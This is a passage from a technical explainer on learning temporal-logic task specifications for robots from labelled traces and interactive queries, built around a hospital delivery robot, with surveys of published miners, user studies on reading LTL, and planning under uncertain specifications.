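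A miner that joins its constraints only with ∧, as NegDis does, also needs a single constraint for each bad trace that rejects it and accepts all the good traces. In some real logs, no such constraint exists for certain bad traces, so NegDis leaves those traces out and fits the rest. The constraints it returns still permit the skipped traces, and the user may not notice without checking the constraints against them.

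## Asking the person: labels, distinguishing traces and hints

The hospital restored its wet-floor rule by labelling the run {scan}; {deliver}; {wet} as bad, but somebody had to think of that run first. A miner can find such runs itself by comparing the formulas that still fit the labels and searching for a run that some accept and others reject. The staff can then judge whether that run is acceptable.

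### Two kinds of question

In a membership query, the person sees one trace and says whether it is acceptable. In an equivalence query, the person sees a formula and says whether it describes exactly the behaviour they want. If they say no, they must also give a counterexample, which is either a good trace that the formula rejects or a bad trace that it accepts.

A nurse can answer membership queries without knowing any logic. She knows that handing over medicine before scanning the wristband is wrong, so she can label the trace {deliver}; {scan} as wrong. An equivalence query about F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan) is much harder. She would have to read the formula, compare it with a rule she has never written down, and notice that it omits wet floor. Roy and Huang don't expect non-experts to manage this, so their miner doesn't use equivalence queries.

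### Miners that need someone to check a formula

Most work on learning from queries goes back to L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 that learns a finite automaton using both kinds of query. L\* uses membership queries to find which beginnings of a run the automaton has to distinguish. For the hospital robot, it has to distinguish {scan} from ∅, because adding {deliver} makes the first run acceptable and the second unacceptable. Once L\* has an automaton that fits all the answers, it asks an equivalence query, and a counterexample reveals a difference it missed. Roy and Huang note that the link between behaviour and structure is less direct for formulas, so formula miners have to choose their queries in other ways.

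Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, use only equivalence queries. Their miner finds a smallest LTLf formula that fits the examples so far, and the person either confirms it or gives a counterexample. The miner adds any counterexample to the examples and searches again, raising the size limit whenever no formula within it fits. Each counterexample rules out at least the formula just proposed, so the number of queries is at most exponential in the size of the intended formula. The corresponding bound for learning an automaton is doubly exponential, because the automaton can be far larger than the formula.

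In the tests, a program that knew the intended formula answered the queries. Six formulas of two to four nodes took 5 to 11 counterexamples each. Determining the smallest automaton for the same six requirements takes 22 to 42 examples.

In this loop, a preference for short formulas can't by itself make the final formula omit a requirement. If the miner proposes F deliver, a person who understands the formula can reply with {deliver}, a bad run that the formula accepts, and the miner tries another formula. But the miner stops as soon as the person approves a formula, so if the person doesn't notice that a clause is missing, it stays missing.

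Linard and Tůmová applied both kinds of query to signal temporal logic in 2020. Their miner, as Roy and Huang describe it, grows a decision tree as labels arrive and checks equivalence by measuring the distance between its formula and the intended one. A person can't measure that distance for a rule they haven't written down, though a program can in an experiment where the intended formula is known.

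### Miners that show behaviour instead

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, replaced the equivalence query with a comparison between two candidates. Their tool, LtlTalk, starts from one sentence and one demonstration. In their example, the user types "take one red item from (7,4)" and steers a robot across a grid to fetch it, passing over a wet tile on the way. LtlTalk then proposes four tasks that fit:

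- pick up one red item there
- pick up one item of any colour there
- pick up every red item there
- cross a wet tile, then pick up every red item there

LtlTalk takes its two highest-ranked candidates and builds a simple grid and a short run that satisfies only one of them. First it shows the robot picking up a green triangle. The user rejects this, which removes "any colour". Next it shows the robot staying dry and taking one of two red items. The user accepts, which removes both tasks that require every red item, including the one with the accidental rule about the wet tile.

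Across ten tasks with five runs each, LtlTalk recovered the intended formula in 38 of 50 runs and asked 2.4 questions on average. Before it asked any questions, its top-ranked candidate was right in only 15 runs. LtlTalk ranks candidates partly by how well their words match the sentence, and without the sentence only 9 of the 50 runs succeeded.

The questions only let the person choose among the candidates that LtlTalk proposes, and it proposed at most five. Two of the tasks needed formulas of size five, but the limit was four, so all ten runs on those tasks failed. After Gavran and colleagues raised the limit, LtlTalk still failed on one of the two tasks, fetching an item from each of two places in either order, because it returned a shorter formula that fixed the order. A second demonstration solved the problem.

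LtlTalk also invents some labels. It assumes that the user stops as soon as the task is done, so it labels every shorter beginning of the demonstration as bad. Without these labels, the number of successful runs fell from 38 to 16. The assumption can still backfire. If a nurse demonstrates {scan}; {deliver}; ∅ because she lets the robot roll on for a moment, LtlTalk would label {scan}; {deliver} as bad. The hospital's rule accepts that run, so the rule could no longer be a candidate. (*Interactive Learning from Natural Language* (2022) also combines a description, a few demonstrations and questions, but learns signal temporal logic.)

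In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) build on the clause-counting Bayesian method, which gives each formula a probability. The probability that a run is acceptable is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies. To question the person, the robot performs a run for which this total is as close as possible to 0.5.

Suppose the robot is sure that it must place the bowl and must not touch the fork, and gives a 30% chance that the plate has to come before the bowl. The robot would learn nothing from asking about a run that places the plate and then the bowl, which is certainly acceptable, or one that places the fork, which is certainly unacceptable. A run that places only the bowl has a 70% chance of being acceptable, so the robot performs that one and asks the person whether it was acceptable.

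In simulations, the researchers gave the miner two demonstrations followed by one to six further runs. These were questions chosen in this way, random behaviour for the teacher to judge, or more demonstrations. The chosen questions brought the learned formulas closest to the true ones. Extra demonstrations made the miner about as confident, but often in the wrong formula. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, similar demonstrations led it to favour formulas with too many constraints. The size principle would have this effect. With a question, however, the robot can deliberately break an order that the demonstrations shared only by accident.

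They also tested the method with 27 people, each of whom taught a robot to set a table with two demonstrations and three answers. For a task in which three items had to be placed in a fixed order, the most probable formula was the true one for 14 of 21 people and one clause off for four more. For a task with an optional fork and knife, it was the true one for two of six. The robot never set the table incorrectly in its test runs, but it was trying to satisfy its whole range of likely formulas, so an unnecessary constraint would rarely have caused a visible mistake.

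### Comparing one rival at a time

Roy and Huang's miner keeps every formula that fits, within a limit on size and temporal depth, instead of a shortlist. It works as follows:

1. The person labels some traces to start with (ten in the experiments).
2. The miner builds the version space from those labels, and a smallest formula in it becomes the hypothesis.
3. The miner picks another formula from the version space, called the rival.
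4. It looks for a distinguishing trace, which one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the formulas mean the same thing, and the miner discards the rival without asking anything.
5. Otherwise, the person labels the trace. The label contradicts exactly one of the two formulas. If it contradicts the hypothesis, the rival becomes the new hypothesis.
6. The miner removes every formula that disagrees with the label and goes back to step 3. It stops when no rivals are left.

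For step 4, the miner first searches a pool of short traces for one that satisfies only one of the two formulas. If it finds none, it builds traces one step at a time, trying every possible next step and rewriting each formula as a requirement on the rest of the trace. After the step {scan}, for example, the hospital's rule becomes F deliver ∧ G ¬wet. The search ends when it reaches a trace that satisfies only one formula. Only finitely many pairs of rewritten formulas can arise, so the search can also prove that no distinguishing trace exists.

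Here is a short run for the hospital robot. To keep it small, suppose that only six formulas are in the version space after the three demonstrations:

- F deliver
- G F deliver
- G(¬wet ∧ F deliver)
- F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan)
- the intended rule, F deliver ∧ G ¬wet ∧ (¬deliver U scan)
- the intended rule with its clauses in a different order

The miner starts with the smallest, F deliver, as its hypothesis and takes the rivals in order of size.

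| Rival | Trace shown | Hospital's answer | Formulas removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G F deliver | {scan}; {deliver}; ∅ | acceptable | G F deliver and G(¬wet ∧ F deliver) |
| F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan) | {deliver} | unacceptable | F deliver |
| the intended rule | {scan}; {wet}; {deliver} | unacceptable | F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan) |
| the reordered rule | none exists | no question | the reordered rule |

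The first answer removes a spurious constraint, and the other two restore dropped ones. The hospital answers three questions and never sees a formula.

These traces are easier to picture than some the real miner would produce. Its search favours short traces. For the third question, the shortest is {scan, deliver, wet}, in which the robot scans, delivers and stands in a puddle at the same step. A nurse can still judge that run, but she may wonder how it could happen.

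Real runs need more questions. Roy and Huang's miner needed 20 labels, including the first two, to learn the rule that a robot must deliver each object before the next pickup.

### What the identification theorem guarantees

Roy and Huang prove that this procedure finds the intended rule, or an equivalent formula, if the rule is in the set of formulas that the miner searches, the labels are right, and step 4 finds a distinguishing trace whenever one exists. If the set contains K formulas that differ in meaning, the miner asks at most K − 1 questions after the initial labels.

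The labels follow the intended rule, so no label can remove it from the version space. Each question separates two formulas, so each answer removes at least one meaning. The miner stops only when every remaining formula means the same as the hypothesis. The intended rule is one of these formulas, so the hypothesis means the same as the intended rule.

Most answers remove many formulas at once, so the miner usually needs far fewer labels than the bound of K − 1. For intended formulas of seven nodes, it generated 3.9 million candidates on average and needed 21 labels, including the first ten. Halving a list of 3.9 million until one formula was left would take about 22 steps.

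The first condition needs the most care because the questions can't reveal that it has failed. Each question separates two formulas that fit all the earlier labels. Whatever the person answers, one of the two fits the new label as well, so the miner always has a formula left.

A size limit of six nodes would remove both versions of the intended rule from the example. The miner would then stop after the second question and return F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan), even though the hospital had answered every question correctly. It would never have shown the hospital a trace with a puddle. A real miner would probably ask about puddles, because other formulas of up to six nodes mention wet floor, but it would still return a wrong formula. The four near misses described earlier did expose this limit, because the hospital chose them without regard to which formulas the miner was comparing.

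Wrong answers go unnoticed for the same reason. If a nurse accepts a puddle run by mistake, the miner, like any exact miner, excludes the intended rule, but it can still return another formula.

### What the experiments found

Roy and Huang tested the miner on 36 intended formulas of two to seven nodes. For 20 of them, the miner could query any sequence of steps, which they call a free trace. The other 16 concerned simulated environments (an office, a taxi and two layouts of a room with a locked door), and the miner could query only sequences possible in those environments. They ran each formula five times, for a total of 100 runs on free traces and 80 in environments.

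The miner succeeded in all 180 runs when it compared its hypothesis with every rival. In addition to the ten initial labels, it asked an average of 6.2 questions on free traces and 2.5 in environments.

The researchers also varied the order in which the miner compared rivals. It could start with the smallest, those that behaved most like the hypothesis, those that behaved least like it, or those whose distinguishing trace split the version space most evenly. The miner found every intended formula with all four orders, and the average number of labels on free traces ranged only from 15.7 to 16.2. If the miner compares every rival, a preference among formulas affects how many questions it asks, but not which formula it returns.

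The order matters much more if the miner stops early. In a second version, the miner compared the hypothesis with only the three highest-ranked rivals and stopped if none of them led to a question.

| Order of rivals | Free traces: successes out of 100 | Environments: successes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| smallest first | 92 | 40 |
| most similar first | 64 | 40 |
| least similar first | 100 | 41 |
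| most even split first | 100 | 64 |

Starting with the most similar rivals did badly because these were often rewordings of the hypothesis. The search ended after three rewordings in a row, even when some formulas with different meanings had not yet been compared. Stopping early also saved the person few labels, since comparing every rival took at most 2.5 more labels on average on free traces and between 1.8 and 3.8 more in environments.

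In all these runs, a program stood in for the person and labelled every trace correctly. The size limit was one node above the size of the intended formula, so the search always included that formula. The experiments therefore confirm that the method works when the theorem's conditions hold, but they don't show how it would perform with people who mislabel traces or with a badly chosen limit. Roy and Huang leave tests with people, wrong labels and an unknown formula size to future work.

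A language model could do some of the labelling. In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025) use one to answer membership queries from a task description. They report that the miner then learns much more from each demonstration, although it learns automata instead of formulas. The quality of the labels is limited by the description. If the hospital's description never mentions wet floor, the model's label for a run through a puddle would be a guess, and a wrong label would remove the intended rule in Roy and Huang's miner.

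### Hints as preferences and as restrictions

Because a label doesn't explain what is wrong with a run, Roy and Huang also let the miner prompt the person for a hint. A first-level hint names the kind of problem, such as a missing event, a forbidden event or a wrong order. Each kind corresponds to a family of formulas. A missing event points to formulas such as F a and G(b → F a). A second-level hint states a requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which a person or program then has to translate into a formula.

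The miner can use a first-level hint as a preference, by ranking, or as a restriction, by pruning. When ranking, it first compares the rival formulas that resemble the hinted family, but keeps all the others. When pruning, it searches the hinted family first and considers other formulas only if nothing in that family fits. The experiment is an unusually direct test of preferences against restrictions because the same miner receives the same hint in both forms. The miner uses second-level hints only for pruning.

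The table gives the results when the miner compared every rival.

| Use of the hint | Labels with correct hints, free traces / environments | Successes with wrong hints, free traces | Successes with wrong hints, environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| no hint | 16.2 / 12.5 | 100 of 100 (no hint given) | 80 of 80 (no hint given) |
| type of problem, ranking | 16.0 / 12.4 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| type of problem, pruning | 14.6 / 10.5 | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |
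| stated requirement, pruning | 14.1 / 11.9 | 58 of 100 | not reported |

(The label counts in the last row cover only the formulas for which such a hint was possible. Without the hint, those needed 16.0 and 13.7 labels.)

Using a correct hint as a restriction saved the person about two labels, while using it as a preference saved almost none. But when the hint was wrong, the restriction often kept the miner from ever finding the intended formula, whereas the preference did no lasting harm.

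More questions don't repair the damage, because some formula in the hinted family still fits after each one. In practice, the miner leaves that family only if the ten initial labels rule out every formula in it.

The figure of 58 probably overstates the harm from wrong requirements. For one intended formula, G F a, the wrong requirement was F a, which counts as wrong only because a trace with no steps satisfies G F a but not F a. The miner returned F G a, which differs from G F a only on that empty trace, so this failure would not matter to a hospital. But the researchers chose wrong requirements that were as close to right as possible, and a confused person might give worse ones.

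Ranking is more useful when the miner stops early. When the miner compared only three rivals at a time, correct hints about the type of problem raised the number of successes in environments from 40 to 64 out of 80, because the hints ranked rivals that led to real questions higher.

### Formulas that agree only in one environment

Some formulas differ in meaning but accept exactly the same runs among those possible in a given environment. Roy and Huang call such formulas equivalent relative to the environment. In the taxi simulation, let p mean that the passenger is in the taxi and g that the taxi has delivered the passenger. The formula F g requires a delivery, and F(p ∧ F g) also requires the passenger to be in the taxi first. A delivery is impossible without a pickup, so both formulas accept the same possible runs.

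The version of the identification theorem for environments guarantees only a formula that is equivalent in this weaker sense. If the intended rule is F(p ∧ F g), the miner may return F g, and this counts as a success in the experiment. On free traces, 85 of the 100 successful runs returned the intended formula, apart from differences in notation, compared with only 30 of 80 in environments. Some of the other 50 formulas may be harmless rewordings, but others, like F g, are equivalent to the intended formula only as long as the environment stays the same.

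Suppose the taxi company later adds a second taxi that can make the same trip. The first taxi could then satisfy F g by staying parked while the second carries the passenger, even though the intended rule would still require the first taxi to carry the passenger.

The same problem arises in the building without puddles, where the miner treats the rules with and without G ¬wet as equivalent and so generates no questions about wet floor. But a question, unlike a demonstration, can describe a run that couldn't happen there today. A nurse can judge a run through an imaginary puddle. If the hospital allows questions about such runs, the miner can recover the wet-floor rule before the robot needs it.

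Free traces require more questions, some of them about absurd situations. Restricting the miner to possible runs lets it discard around 300 rivals per run in the environments without asking, compared with 12 to 20 on free traces. A sensible compromise would be to add to the simulated building only the changes that the hospital can foresee, such as puddles, blocked corridors and broken lifts.

### Testing the final formula on random runs

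After the miner has chosen a formula, it can test the formula on P new traces, drawn at random and labeled by the person. The formula passes if it agrees with every label. By the same argument as for the Occam bound, a formula with error above ε passes with probability at most e^(−εP). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε shows that if the formula passes, the person can be 1 − δ confident that its error is at most ln(1/δ)/P. For 60 tests and 95% confidence, this is ln(20)/60, or about 5%.

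Roy and Huang applied this test to the formulas from the runs that compared only three rivals at a time. On free traces, 44 of these formulas were wrong, and 60 tests caught all of them. In environments, 135 were wrong, and 60 tests caught only 3. Even 300 tests caught only 21 and missed all 15 wrong formulas for the taxi.

The bound still held, because the wrong formulas that escaped detection mislabelled at most 0.2% of random runs, far below 5%. An error rate of 0.2% has only an 11% chance of showing up in 60 tests, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 tests. The actions in the test runs were chosen at random, and a taxi driven this way rarely picks up a passenger and takes them to the right place. Two formulas that disagree only about completed trips, which are the taxi's purpose, will therefore agree on nearly every test.

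Comparing the remaining candidate formulas is a much better use of time for a person with limited patience. It fixed all 135 wrong formulas with fewer than four extra labels per run on average, whereas the random tests needed 60 labels to catch 3 of them. Random tests can still reveal that a size limit excludes the intended rule, which comparing candidates can't. A random test can contradict every remaining formula because the miner doesn't choose the trace to separate two of its own candidates.

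## Checking a learned formula before it is used

Suppose the questions and tests leave the hospital with the formula F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan), which allows the robot onto wet floor. The usual last safeguard is for somebody to read the formula before the robot gets it, and people often defend short formulas because they are easy to read. This safeguard works only if the reader understands the clauses in the formula and also notices that G ¬wet is missing.

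### Misreading a clause

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand individual formulas. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL. The researchers first collected typical errors from 90 students, then tested three more groups. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into LTL, and judged whether traces satisfied formulas.

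| Group | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The until operator caused much of the confusion. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 read x U y as if y did not have to happen. Someone who reads ¬deliver U scan this way would think that a robot that never delivers can skip the scan. Others believed that x must become false when y becomes true, which would require the robot to hand over the medicine in the same step as it first scans the wristband.

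The hospital could instead write its own formula and have a program compare it with the learned one, but people made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. The most common mistake was leaving out a G. For example, a nurse who writes ¬wet when she means G ¬wet bans puddles only at the first step.

These surveys measured how people misread clauses. They never asked whether a formula covered everything that somebody wanted.

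### Noticing that a clause is missing

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested whether people could tell if a signal temporal logic specification guarantees a win. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, with specifications for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and avoid the red players. For each of 30 specifications, participants chose one of three answers: blue wins in every run that satisfies it, no run can satisfy it, or blue loses in at least one run that satisfies it.

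The third answer describes a dropped constraint, and the second describes a spurious constraint severe enough to make the task impossible. (A milder spurious constraint, which only rules out some of the winning runs, would count as valid here.)

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%. Participants usually answered "valid", both for valid specifications and for those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning run, when they needed to consider every run the specification allowed.

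Translating the symbols into English didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred it. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 people who had it were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

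*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. Its 55 participants played a simpler game with only two answers, valid and invalid. Two of the three groups had to produce three winning runs before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid", and one of these groups also learned whether its runs satisfied the specification. These two groups took about twice as long as the control group, but their scores of 66% and 67% were not significantly different from the control group's 62%.

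In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved a bad specification were more likely than those who rejected it to have supplied runs that really satisfied it. This suggests that they could read and apply the clauses but did not notice that the clauses allowed runs they should have forbidden. One participant had a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

Neither study found that errors rose significantly with formula length or nesting. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend in that direction for specifications of 17 to 49 symbols, and Hurley and colleagues used specifications of 43 to 97 symbols. Studies of this size could have missed a modest effect, and the robot's rule, at about 11 symbols, is shorter than any they tested. Still, there is little evidence that short formulas are easier to check. Even if shortness does prevent misreading, readers can't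 learn from the formula what the miner left out.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people with no training in logic could write LTLf queries about an agent's behaviour in a guided interface and understand the results. This suggests that ordinary users can handle at least some temporal logic. But someone checking a formula for an omission, unlike someone writing a query, doesn't already know what to look for.

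People seem to check a formula better by judging example runs than by reading it. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called pick, which takes several candidates from a language model and asks the user to accept or reject examples that distinguish them. In one task, the candidates were four incorrect text patterns for calendar dates. Only 26% of the people who inspected the list noticed that none was right, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples.

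That test used text patterns, not temporal logic, though Prasad and colleagues report that novices who used the pick tool did as well as trained participants on LTL. The tool can detect that every candidate is wrong because it drops a candidate after two votes against it and accepts the last one only after the user has approved enough examples that fit it. Roy and Huang's miner, by contrast, stops as soon as it has no competing candidates left to compare.

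The hospital can use the same idea. Before anyone sees the learned formula, the staff list the hazards they care about and write one bad run for each. A program then checks whether the formula rejects every one of these runs. The hints in Roy and Huang's miner serve a similar purpose. A hazard that nobody remembers will still be missing from the list, but the staff no longer have to look for gaps in the formula by reading its symbols.

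### Planning with several formulas

The hospital also doesn't have to commit to one formula. A Bayesian miner gives each formula a probability, and the robot can plan with the whole collection. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, define four ways to score a run. In each, a formula contributes +1 if the run satisfies it and −1 if it doesn't:

- Most likely formula: use only the formula with the highest probability.
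- Maximum coverage: add up the contributions of all the formulas, ignoring their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: multiply each contribution by the formula's probability, then add them up.
- Chance-constrained: take formulas in order of probability until their total reaches at least 1 − δ, discard the rest, and score as for minimum regret. A larger δ keeps fewer formulas.

Suppose the robot's miner has kept three formulas, with these invented probabilities:

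- φ₁ = F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan), 0.40
- φ₂ = the intended rule, 0.35
- φ₃ = G(¬wet ∧ F deliver), 0.25

The most likely formula, φ₁, omits G ¬wet. The robot can take a short route through a puddle or a longer dry one, and on the dry route it can stop at the handover or move away afterwards.

| Run | Satisfies | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
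| {scan}; {wet}; {deliver} | φ₁ | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| {scan}; ∅; ∅; {deliver} | φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| {scan}; ∅; ∅; {deliver}; ∅ | φ₁, φ₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Under the most likely formula, all three runs score the same, so a planner that breaks ties by speed drives through the puddle. Under the other three criteria, the robot avoids the puddle because the formulas that forbid wet floor outweigh the single formula that permits it, or at least lower the score of the wet run. With δ at 0.6, however, only φ₁ would remain, and the robot would drive through the puddle again.

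This caution also applies to spurious constraints. Maximum coverage and minimum regret both favour ending the run at the handover, because φ₃ requires it and ending there violates none of the other candidate formulas.

If every route is wet, a robot that minimizes regret still crosses the puddle. Crossing scores −0.2, and staying in the dock scores −1 because all three formulas require a delivery. The hospital might prefer the robot to wait for help, but the scoring does not account for some violations being worse than others.

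No criterion helps if every retained formula omits the requirement. If F deliver and F scan replace φ₂ and φ₃, all three formulas accept the run {scan}; {wet}; {deliver}, so it gets the highest possible score under every criterion, whatever the probabilities. If a template or size limit excludes G ¬wet from the hypothesis space, keeping more formulas from that space can't recover it.

Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on the dinner-table task, using the 25 formulas their earlier miner had kept after learning from 30 demonstrations. The true rule was only the fourth most likely, and the most likely one lacked a required order. The researchers ran each trained policy 20,000 times in simulation.

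| Criterion | Formulas used | Constraint violations | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

On a physical robot arm, the most likely formula led to violations in eight of 20 runs, and the other criteria led to none. The test favored the method because the researchers chose their most uncertain set of formulas, and the true rule was among them. The minimum-regret policy's caution also limited it to fewer than a third of the 6,720 acceptable orders.

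### Rerunning the miner with other settings

A miner that returns only one formula gives no probabilities, but the hospital can still check how much the formula depends on the miner's settings. It can rerun the miner on the same data with a larger size limit, a different template or a different way of counting nodes, and list which clauses appear or disappear.

The comparison should be based on meaning, because the same clause can be written in different ways. To check whether a formula enforces G ¬wet, a program searches for a trace that satisfies the formula but has a wet step. If no such trace exists, the formula enforces the clause.

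Here are four runs of the earlier template miner, with its shapes G ¬a, F a and ¬a U b, on the three demonstrations.

| Setting | Deliver | Stay dry | Scan before delivering | End on a delivery | Avoid the lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original three shapes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| add the shape G F a | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| remove the shape ¬a U b | yes | yes | no | no | no |
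| record the lift as well | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Three clauses depend on the settings. Two are accidents, but the third is the scanning rule, which the hospital needs. Deleting all three would let the robot hand over medicine before checking the wristband. It is safer to check each clause by asking a nurse whether a run that the formulas disagree about is acceptable. The nurse can answer without reading a formula. The first and third formulas disagree about {deliver}; {scan}, and the first and second disagree about {scan}; {deliver}; ∅.

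A stable clause isn't necessarily a real requirement either. If the log had recorded the horn from the start and nobody had sounded it, "never sound the horn" would appear in all four rows. Conversely, none of these shapes can express "scan again after every pickup", so that rule would be missing from every row even if the hospital depended on it. Stability shows that a clause doesn't depend on the settings varied between reruns, but the reruns share the same demonstrations and most of the same propositions, so errors from those will persist.

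If a miner returns the smallest formula that fits and has found one with five nodes, rerunning it with a limit of 20 nodes instead of six can't change the size of its answer, so the hospital learns nothing from the rerun. To learn more, the hospital would have to change how it counts nodes or ask the miner for more than one formula that fits. As shown earlier, counting ¬ as its own node can change which of two formulas is smaller, and therefore which requirement the miner drops.

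Raising the node limit is much more informative when the miner prefers restrictive formulas. In the earlier example with the lift and the horn, nine nodes were too few to hold both the scanning rule and the accidental bans. A larger limit would make room for both, so if the scanning rule then appeared, the hospital would know that the first limit had kept it out.

### What the robot does with a wrong formula

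If the formula lacks G ¬wet, a planner that looks for the shortest route will send the robot through any puddle on it, and can prove that the route satisfies the formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that such a guarantee holds only relative to the specification, the way its terms map onto the world, and the actions in the planner's model. A monitor that uses the same formula won't raise an alarm when the robot enters the puddle.

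A reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error from rewards, finds the same shortcut. In Shah, Li and Shah's construction, a program rewrites the formula after each step, much as Roy and Huang's search does. The learner gets +1 when the task is complete, −1 when it has broken the formula, and 0 until then. Learners usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an eight-step route through the puddle is worth 0.95⁸ = 0.66 and a 12-step dry route is worth 0.95¹² = 0.54, so the robot learns to cross the puddle even though nobody told it to prefer faster routes. If the formula includes G ¬wet, stepping in the puddle earns −1, so the dry route is worth more.

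Even when the formula is correct, the construction treats the task as complete once only a prohibition such as G ¬wet remains. For the hospital's rule, that happens at the handover, so the learner gets no penalty for driving through a puddle on the way back. The designer has to make the return trip part of the task, for instance by also requiring the robot to reach its dock.

A spurious constraint can make the task impossible. Suppose the formula includes G ¬lift, but the lift is the only way to reach a patient upstairs. A planner will report that no plan exists, and somebody will probably find the faulty clause. The fault is less obvious with a reinforcement learner. Taking the lift earns a reward of −1 and waiting in the dock earns 0, so the best policy is never to leave the dock, which staff may mistake for a failure of training.

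Keeping several formulas can solve this problem if the ban isn't in all of them. If formulas with a total probability of 0.3 ban the lift and the rest accept the trip, a delivery by lift scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 under minimum regret, before discounting. This is higher than the score for waiting, so the robot takes the lift.

If there is also a ramp, the robot uses it, and the staff may never learn that the formula bans the lift. If the formula also omits G ¬wet, the robot will go up the ramp even when the ramp is wet and the lift is dry and quicker.
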